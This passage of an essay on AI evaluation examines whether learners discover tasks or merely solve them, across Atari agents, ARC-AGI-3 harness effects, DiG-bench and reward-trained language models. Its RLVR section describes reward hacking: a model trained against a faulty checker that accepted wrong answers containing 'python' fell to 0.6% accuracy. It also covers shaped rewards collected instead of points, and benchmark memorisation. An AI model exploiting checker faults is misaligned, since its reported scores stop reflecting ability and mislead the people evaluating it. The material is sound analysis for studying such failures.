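With the reward alone, the programs had hardly begun to learn Tennis or Breakout. Random play scores about 1.7 in Breakout, and a score of −23 in Tennis means losing almost every point. With the manual, they clearly learned something. The results for Ms. Pac-Man are less impressive, because random play usually scores about 307, more than PPO scored with or without the manual. When the game gave its points at the normal times, the manual no longer improved the final score, although Wu and colleagues report that it still sped up training.

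One would expect this if the manual mainly helps with discovery. When a game gives points often, a program can already learn from them which events are good, so the manual adds little. When the only score comes at the end, it doesn't show which of thousands of moves earned it.

The paper's largest speed-up was in Breakout, where a program called Agent57 scored 2 after a million steps without the manual and reached the same score in 112 times fewer steps with it. A score of 2 is so low that the speed-up is probably only over a program that had learned almost nothing.

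The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the manual. In these three games, the researchers read the positions of objects from the console's memory and used them to detect each touch, while the comparison programs got no rewards based on this information. A better control would give extra rewards for the same touches, but with the yes and no answers shuffled. In Skiing, the researchers detected objects from the screen instead, and the program's score was 60% better than random play but still well behind that of the best program, which needed 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at 60 frames a second.

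The extra rewards also aren't potential-based, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A program could learn to collect touches instead of points, as the bicycle program earned rewards for progress by riding in circles. In these games the extra reward and the score rose together, so this doesn't seem to have happened.

### Advice in words

*TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned 23 Atari games into written descriptions and had three small language models choose the moves. Adding a short manual or a record of expert play more than doubled scores on average, but over 90% of the combinations tested stayed below 10% of human performance.

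Every model got a summary of the game, its winning condition and a list of legal moves, so it didn't have to work out the task from reward alone. The models still played very badly, so most of their trouble was probably with solving the task. Li and colleagues infer that current language models lack the mechanisms for long reasoning, but results from models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can't support a conclusion about much larger ones.

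Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a program that learns from play and advice together. Its ten games show only coloured squares, and players have to work out what each colour does. The program keeps 20 candidate sets of rules T and judges each by how well it explains both its experience E and the advice L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T).

A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed the rules T would write the advice L. Suppose the program starts with equal probabilities that yellow squares are deadly or harmless, and a warning to avoid yellow is 20 times as likely from a player who believes they are deadly as from one who believes they are harmless. The warning raises the odds that they are deadly to 20 to 1 before the program has touched one, whereas without it the program might have to lose a life to find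 out.

The researchers also had 120 people play, some with only their own experience and others with advice from an earlier human player or from the program. They report that advice sped up learning in both people and the program by reducing risky moves and leading to important discoveries sooner. They also tested a version of the program that knows the true rules from the start. This is a useful control for any game because its failures can't come from not knowing the task.

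### Fast learning or a head start

People may learn a game quickly because they recognise its objects, because they know what the goal of a game usually is, or because they learn more from each experience. Dubey and colleagues best isolate the first cause, because they changed the pictures and kept the rules. Hiding all the visual clues made people about 11 times slower, but part of that slowdown comes from losing hints about the goal, such as the key and the door.

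None of these experiments removes people's general knowledge of games. Even in the hardest version, players knew that the game had an end they could reach, because the researchers had asked them to finish it. Dubey and colleagues mention other expectations they didn't test, such as that moving up and to the right usually means progress. The princess game shows that such expectations affect behaviour, but not how much time they normally save. Researchers could measure that by comparing experienced players with people who have never played a video game, on games with ordinary and unusual goals.

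Faster learning is the hardest to isolate. In the smaller game, the program needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did. If hiding every clue made people 11 times slower there too, the program would still need about 120 times as many. That remaining gap reflects people's knowledge of gravity, arrow keys and games as well as any advantage in learning. The program was also an early one, and later programs are far more efficient without any of that knowledge.

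Sample efficiency is therefore a fair way to compare learners that start with the same knowledge, as the single network and the group of five did on Atari 100K. When a person is compared with a program, it reflects what each brings to the game as well as how each learns. Since a person's knowledge can't be taken away, it is easier to give some of it to a program, as Colas and colleagues did with their assumptions about what rules a game can have, and measure how much of the gap disappears.

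## Tests that withhold the instructions on purpose

Nobody could have told the Atari programs how to play, but some testers who could give instructions choose to withhold them.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, two computer scientists who want to measure people, animals and machines on one scale, defend withholding instructions on grounds of fairness. In The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?*, they argue that a test for all three can't use language even for its instructions, so it has to convey the task through rewards and penalties. ARC Prize (2026), a foundation that builds tests for AI, has a more ambitious reason. It contrasts AI that can follow instructions with AI that can explore and adapt in unfamiliar situations, and it wants to measure the exploring. If that is what intelligence consists of, a program that has to be told the goal first hasn't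 done part of what the test is meant to measure.

The opposing view is that a test should measure discovering the task separately from solving it, for the reasons given in the discussion of the mice and rats.

### A sum over every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put discovery into the definition of intelligence itself. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define the intelligence of an agent π as

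Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent's policy, which chooses each action from the observations and rewards received so far and the agent's own past actions.
- μ is an environment, a program that takes each action and returns an observation and a reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer could run and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
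- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. With K = 10 the weight is 1/1,024, and with K = 20 it is about one in a million, so simple environments count for much more.

The policy π does not take the environment μ as an input, so the same policy is used in every environment, and the agent can find out which one it is in only by acting and observing the results. Suppose two environments have equal weight, look identical and last for ten key presses. In one, each press of the left key earns 0.1, and in the other, each press of the right key does. An agent that knows which environment it is in can earn 1 in both. An agent that doesn't know has to guess its first press, so it loses at least 0.05 on average and can average at most 0.95. If another agent averages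 0.85, its score under this definition doesn't show whether it was slow to find the correct key or knew the key and kept missing it.

Some environments in E would print instructions on the screen, but an agent that couldn't read would first have to discover what the words meant.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. The lengths also depend on the programming language. A practical test has to use a sample of environments.

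### When Q-learning keeps up with people

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried a practical test of this kind in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents*. The subject moved among a few cells and had to work out where the rewards would be, while rewards and penalties moved too. A small group of people and a program using Q-learning, the method behind the first Atari program, did the same exercises and got similar scores.

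Hardly anyone believes that simple Q-learning, which can't hold a conversation or plan a journey, is as intelligent as a person. If it scores about the same as people on a test of general intelligence, the most likely explanation is that the exercises were too narrow. The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula make this problem more likely, because a test that follows them consists mostly of very simple environments, in which Q-learning's table of values works well.

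The exercises also gave Q-learning an advantage in finding out what the task was. It receives reward through a separate input and is designed to increase it, whereas a person has to work out what on the screen is the reward. People may also look for more complicated patterns than the exercises contain.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge in The Conversation that algorithms beat people on some instances of their test. They take this as evidence that such tests are falsifiable and can lead to better ones, such as tests with other agents in the environment. That response is reasonable, but it conflicts with their aim of measuring intelligence without using people as the standard, because researchers who reject a test when people don't win it are still using that standard.

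### Children and programs looking for fruit

The Animal-AI Environment keeps the goal the same and changes the obstacles. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) describes a simulated arena with versions of tasks from animal psychology, such as detours and mazes. The player looks for coloured balls called fruit. Green fruit earns points and ends the level, yellow fruit earns points, and red fruit ends the level in failure. The player loses points over time, and loses them faster on orange floor.

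These rules hold in every task. For a competition in 2019, developers received the arena and its objects but not the 300 test tasks. Their programs could therefore learn in training that reaching green fruit earns a reward, and then face new problems in getting to the fruit.

The researchers compared 30 of these programs with 52 children aged 6 to 10, who played 40 of the tasks online. Children and programs did about equally well at basic navigation. The children were significantly better when they had to take a detour, work out by elimination where the fruit was, or allow for fruit that had gone out of sight. Both did badly at tasks that required tools.

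The navigation tasks serve as a control. A program that crosses an open floor to the green fruit has evidently learned that green fruit is worth reaching, so if it fails at a detour, the reason is probably not that it doesn't know the goal. It may still have learned a narrower task than its developer intended, such as heading for any green fruit in view. Failures on the tool tasks are harder to interpret, because the player may not have found out that a block can help, or may be unable to push it to the right place.

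### Games with no stated goal

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, withholds the goal too. It has 135 games, 25 public and 110 private. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

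The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go", because a hint like the picture of a key in Dubey and colleagues' game would have given away part of the task. They also gave the games meaningless four-character names. They do assume that players know some basic facts about the world, such as that objects persist and bounce, and that some things move with a purpose.

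Players still get a little instruction. The prompt for the models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human testers got the same prompt, and both humans and models were told which actions were available. The display also shows the current level, so players can tell when they have completed one.

That signal is rare. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and in the public game ls20 a player pressing keys at random completes it once in 355 attempts. The designers checked that a million random steps would not complete the later levels. Frostbite, by contrast, gives points for partial progress.

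The public game tu93 shows how the discoveries build on one another. The player starts with only a pattern of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. Trying the actions reveals what moves and what blocks it, which suggests a maze. The player then has to guess where in the maze to go, and only a new level confirms the guess. The game also has guards, and the player must find out what happens on meeting one. Patrols move around, so a corridor that is safe now may be dangerous a few moves later.

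ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, played tu93 when it could write and run code. The model started with a program to find its way through the maze, added one for combat and another for patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 finished all nine levels.

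### Counting moves against people

ARC Prize scores each completed level by

S = (h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. ARC Prize normally stops a model at five times the human figure, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. A model that beats the baseline can get up to 115% for the level, as *VISTA* (2026), an outside group's study of the same games, also describes. The formula printed in the foundation's paper would allow 132%, because it squares the limit, but the text gives 115%.

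Later levels count for more. In tu93, level 9 has nine times the weight of level 1, and a player who completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/45, or 22%.

Only actions in the game count towards the score, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one without penalty. This suits a test of how much experience a learner needs, but it favours learners that can pay for a lot of computation. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

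To set the baseline, ARC Prize invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Most games had about ten players, who each got one attempt per game and a $5 bonus for every game they finished. A game could enter the test only if at least two people had finished it.

The baseline was originally the number of actions the second-best person took on each level. But in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of moves impossible to reach, however well someone played afterwards. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median among people who completed the level. If the second-best person needs 22 actions, the median person needs 32 and a model takes 44, the switch raises the model's score for the level from 25% to 53%.

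When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one. The foundation's list for the 25 public games adds up to 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) were complete solutions. The baseline for a level leaves out everyone who got stuck there. Only two of 12 people finished the last level of sp80, so its baseline depends on those two.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% has therefore done much better than the average tester.

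### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, every leading model scored below 1% on it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the foundation's revised April paper, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 0.50%.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic trained the model on similar puzzles after the format became public. In a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. These results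 suggest that the model starts some games already expecting the right rules, though they don't show what Anthropic trained it on. A model that does this needs fewer moves to work out the rules, but it isn't necessarily better at discovery.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same semi-private games. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the harness controls what the model can remember, which tools it has and how often it runs, and that the test itself doesn't set these.

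### What the two harnesses keep

A language model usually reasons in private before it replies. OpenAI found that the July version of the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, though the model kept a record of its moves and short notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, about 42 frames fit within that limit. People need about 50 actions for level 6 of the public game vc33, so a model could lose its record of the start of the level before finishing it.

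OpenAI changed the settings to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise older material instead of dropping it, which it calls *compaction*. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is unreliable because Opus 5 was tested on the private games, which are harder.

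OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize has since found a larger effect with Astra. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies.

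| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. That comparison spread widely at the time, including in TNW's own coverage. In the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still about eight times Sol's score.

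The last row of the table is odd: with the Standard harness, the score is twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private works things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. Reading the replies would test this guess.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, but rules out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. The reason is clear from an earlier trial, in which researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited one game and not the other, so they had done part of the work of finding out what the task was.

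### Discovering, remembering or carrying out

Neither of the harnesses in the table gave Astra the rules, so its 99.9% score shows that it could both discover the tasks and carry them out. The lower scores in the Standard harness must come largely from what Astra lacked there. But loss of memory can interfere with discovery as well as with solving, because a player has to repeat forgotten experiments and remake forgotten plans.

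The score alone doesn't show whether a model took too many actions or left levels unfinished. A model would get 62.7% by completing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on levels that carry 63% of the weight and never finishing the rest. Another ARC Prize figure suggests that unfinished games were the main problem. ARC Prize reports 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved in both harnesses. If it ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort settings, there were 480 combinations. The adapter's scores are so high that Astra probably didn't finish most of the other 313 in the Standard harness.

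The Standard harness is a fair way to compare models that all have to keep notes, but the adapter is a better test of whether a model can find out and carry out an unknown task. The designers always meant to test memory, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists it among the capabilities the games would require, along with exploration and finding a goal. ARC Prize also argues that a future system with general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness. But the human testers, who had no notepad, could remember why they had made their last move. A closer human equivalent would be a player who forgot every thought between moves except those written down, and nobody has measured how people do under that condition.

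The foundation's paper offers a way to estimate how many actions people use to discover how a game works. It compares the fewest actions anyone needed on a first attempt with the fewest needed by a player who already understands the game. If those figures were 40 and 25, discovery would have taken 15 actions. The estimate is rough, since a first-time player can also waste moves through poor planning. A tester could make the same comparison for a model by running it with and without the rules.

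In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) created 70 games that hide the rules and the goal from the player. They object that ARC-AGI-3 mixes discovery with visual perception, so their games consist of short strings of text. Players have a limited number of steps for each level, but many games also have a separate practice area where they can experiment without using up these steps.

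In one game, for example, the player has learned to build a bridge over a barrier by activating the letter n. In the next level, the barrier is three characters wide and the bridge is too short to cross it. In the practice area, the player finds that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length. By then it is too late to win the level, so the player lets the steps run out, starts again and carries the symbol to the barrier.

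Without the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. Battleday and colleagues then gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no advice on strategy. It won 69 games, including 51 of the 52 it had lost before, and almost stopped using the practice area. Nearly all its failures therefore came from not finding out the rules. This result comes from one model, and most games had only one run in each condition, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

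The experiment also gives an answer to the dispute over instructions. A test that withholds them can measure discovery well, as long as someone has also run it with the instructions and the subject succeeded. ARC Prize could run this check by giving Astra the rules in the Standard harness. If its score rose to nearly 100%, Astra had been losing points because it hadn't worked out the task. If the score stayed near 63%, Astra would be struggling to carry out a known task without its earlier reasoning.

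Better harnesses did not help with these text games. Battleday and colleagues ran Opus 5 in Prime Agent, a product that had recently reached 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. On their 20 hardest games, this setup did no better than Opus 5 in their basic harness, which already kept the model's reasoning and, for Opus 5, the whole history of each game. Once a model can remember what it has seen and thought, more software may do little to help it find out what the task is.

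They also translated five of the ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed, although it had scored only 0.40% on the official test. The translated games may have been easier than the private ones, and turning a picture into symbols can show the player which cells belong together. Even so, the model could work out the rules of these games from text, so a weakness at discovery was probably not the only thing that held it back on the official test.

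## Language models, which can be told the task

A language model can be given the rules before it starts. In the DiG-bench text games, reading the rules turned nearly all of Gemini's defeats into wins. Developers still train such models by reward, often on problems that the prompt states in full. A mathematics prompt, for example, gives the problem and asks for the answer. The model seems to have nothing left to discover about the task, so we would expect any rise in its score to come from better solving.

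Experiments since 2025 cast doubt on that for some models. Part of the gain comes from the model settling on a way of answering that suits the test, which is closer to finding out what the task is than to becoming able to do it.

### Rewards from an automatic checker

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers and gives the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3. The usual procedure has four steps:

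1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the answers differ.
2. The checker compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training method compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that the better answers become likelier and the worse ones less likely.

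A popular version called GRPO computes each answer's *advantage* as

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, just as an Atari program learns nothing if it never scores.

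Training favours what the checker accepts, whatever the prompt asks for. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies describes checkers that reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Random mistakes of this kind usually do limited harm. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Mistakes that the model can learn to trigger are far worse. When a checker for arithmetic problems also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a checker without that fault.

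### Rewards decided by a coin

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model needs the checker. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several replacements for the answer key. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
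|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about the problem, so it can't have taught the model any mathematics. The model must already have been able to do better than its starting score suggested. Spurious rewards, which have little or no connection to correctness, almost never helped models from two other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, and made some of them worse.

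Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% with words alone. Training with the coin eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that change alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. The estimate is rough because the model may have been using code on the easier problems.

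Much of the improvement that seemed to come from training with the coin can be produced without any training, by changing the prompt. When the researchers made the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt from a prompt made of the meaningless placeholder text that designers use to test page layouts.

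The Python sentence lowered the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model often writes code but does worse with it. Successful reward training made this model use code less, and 94% of its gain came from problems on which it stopped using code. For both Qwen models, then, training helped by changing how often the model used a method it already had.

Some reported gains are overstated because the untrained model's score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers and found that most reported much lower scores for untrained models than the official or standardised tests did. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score on a proper test. A model will score higher if it learns to put its answer where the checker looks for it, but a better prompt or checker would also raise the score.

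### How a coin can push in one direction

With random rewards, a good answer is as likely to gain as to lose, so the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to a safety limit called *clipping*. Once training moves a word's probability more than about 20% away from its old value, rewards that would push it further out have no effect, but those that would push it back still do.

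*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how clipping favours what the model was already likely to write. If a word has a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so it can never reach the upper limit, where it would be pushed back down, but it can reach the lower limit, where it is pushed back up. Over many random rewards, the probability therefore tends to rise. A word at 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the pushes roughly cancel.

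When Shao and colleagues trained models with random rewards and no clipping, some runs improved and others got worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping turns a random reward into a useful one, and holds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen did well on MATH-500 after training with random rewards because it had memorised the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly. It is hard to see how Qwen could answer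 half of the unfinished MATH-500 problems unless they were in its training data.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, with five or ten steps and random numbers. Rewarding accurate answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME exams suggest the same thing. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam, but on the 2025 exam, whose questions are newer than the models' training text, the replacements for the answer key added at most 4.5 points. But each exam has only 30 questions, so ten points is about three questions.

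Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the model. After training with spurious rewards, Qwen assigned a higher probability to the right answers to MATH-500 but a lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20 by copying activity from the trained model into the original, layer by layer. They could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling the activity of particular units in those layers.

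That is good evidence that memory explains much of the gain on MATH-500. Memory doesn't explain everything, because the score on LiveMathBench also rose slightly. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and Yan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to lay out its answers better.

### Random rewards on new problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test questions can't explain their results. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its development. Late versions sometimes improved a lot with random rewards, although Shao and colleagues had found little or no benefit for the finished OLMo models.

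The most informative experiment used strings of random tokens as training questions. One set of prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The other set contained only random tokens. All the rewards were random. Before training, the model scored 20.5% on real test problems. The best of 32 runs with the instruction reached 68.5%, while no run without it ever scored above 23%.

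Neither the questions nor the rewards involved mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. The instruction seems to have prompted the model to answer the way it answers maths problems, and the random updates then changed that behaviour, occasionally for the better. Without the instruction, the updates changed some other behaviour and did not improve its maths.

The best run makes the method look better than it is, because someone picked that run using the test answers. Choosing one run in 32 supplies at most five bits of information, far too little to teach arithmetic, so the result is still evidence of a hidden ability. But a developer without the test answers could not count on getting the good run. In another of Mao and colleagues' experiments, two versions of the model learned from the same answers and the same random rewards. The table shows their results over 16 runs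 each.

| Source of the answers | Version in training | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The averages are much smaller than the best scores. This may partly reconcile these results with those of Wu and colleagues, who saw instability and no reliable gain on clean problems. Here both versions learned from the same answers, yet the later one gained more. This counts against the idea that a more accurate model gains only because it writes fewer wrong answers for the coin to reward.

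A model's score before reward training can be a poor guide to what it will learn. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5%. After training with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Like a mouse that knows a task but still makes errors, the second version was much closer to doing the task than its first score suggested.

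### Sixty-four attempts at the same problem

If reward training only makes existing abilities easier to see, an untrained model should be able to match the trained one when it gets enough attempts. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

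A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.04. Its pass@64 is therefore about 96%, although anyone who tried it once would probably conclude that it couldn't solve the problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

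For example, suppose a test has two problems, and the untrained model solves one on 30% of attempts and the other on 2%. Training then raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts allowed | Untrained model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is more useful to someone who wants one good answer, but it can no longer solve a problem that the untrained model could sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues observed this kind of narrowing during training, as pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. They also found that the untrained models gave reasonable probabilities to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that RLVR made the models better at picking out good solutions they could already produce, whereas training on a stronger model's answers could teach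 them new ones.

With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the working by hand on some of the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the untrained model had solved 25 problems on fewer than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of these had at least one sound solution. For AIME 2024, five of six did, leaving out one unclear case. Lucky guesses are less of a concern for the programming results, because a random guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

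### Whether longer training adds abilities

The clean arithmetic problems provide some evidence on the other side. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after training with accurate rewards, scored higher on average than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, but Llama did not. Sixteen attempts is a weak test, however, because the untrained models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed far more to match the trained ones.

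Other researchers argue that the training was too short or badly ordered. *ProRL* (2025), from a team at Nvidia, reported that longer training let a small model solve problems that its untrained version had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that presents problems in a planned order.

Order and length could matter for the same reason that shaping helps a pigeon. If a model has one chance in a million of solving a hard problem, its groups of answers will almost never contain a success to reward. Training on easier problems first may raise that chance enough for some answers to succeed and be rewarded.

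The example also shows that the two sides can disagree about what counts as new. The untrained model would almost certainly solve the problem in a trillion attempts, so one could say it had the ability all along. But for anyone using the model, a success rate that rises from one in a million to one in two is a new ability. Pass@k can support a claim only up to the number of attempts actually tried.

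The dispute is not settled as of autumn 2026. The evidence that short RLVR training mostly brings out existing abilities is strong for the models that Yue and colleagues tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters. It doesn't show that the same is true of much larger models or much longer training. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that the answer also depends on how much a model had already learned in earlier training. A convincing test would use newly written problems, allow the model thousands of attempts before RLVR training, and include a training run with random rewards. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a routine control.

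### Recognising a task from examples

A user can also show a language model what to do by putting solved examples in the prompt. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways these examples help. In *task recognition*, the model uses the examples to identify a task it learned in training. In *task learning*, it learns a new rule from them.

Suppose the prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". If someone assigns the labels at random and the model still sorts new reviews correctly, it has recognised the task and is ignoring the labels. If the labels are "7" for good reviews and "3" for bad ones, the model has to learn from the examples which number goes with which opinion.

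Pan and colleagues tested three older families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. Recognition alone gave fair results, but larger models and more examples did not improve them. Task learning appeared as the models grew, and it improved with more examples. A follow-up, *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), found that the two abilities compete while a model is learning from text, and that models with stronger competition made poorer use of examples.

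Both mostly concern finding out what the task is. A model that fails when it has to label film reviews "7" or "3" may still understand the reviews. Experimenters can check this by stating the labelling rule in the prompt.

### Practising for the test

Models also differ in how much preparation they have had for a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this preparation from memorising the questions. A developer can legitimately train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions without including any from the test, but this gives the model an advantage over one that has rarely seen the format.

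Model A might score 65% and model B 50% when only A has had such practice. If both then receive the same practice and score 66%, the original gap came from A's earlier practice. If B still scores 50%, A is probably better at the problems themselves.

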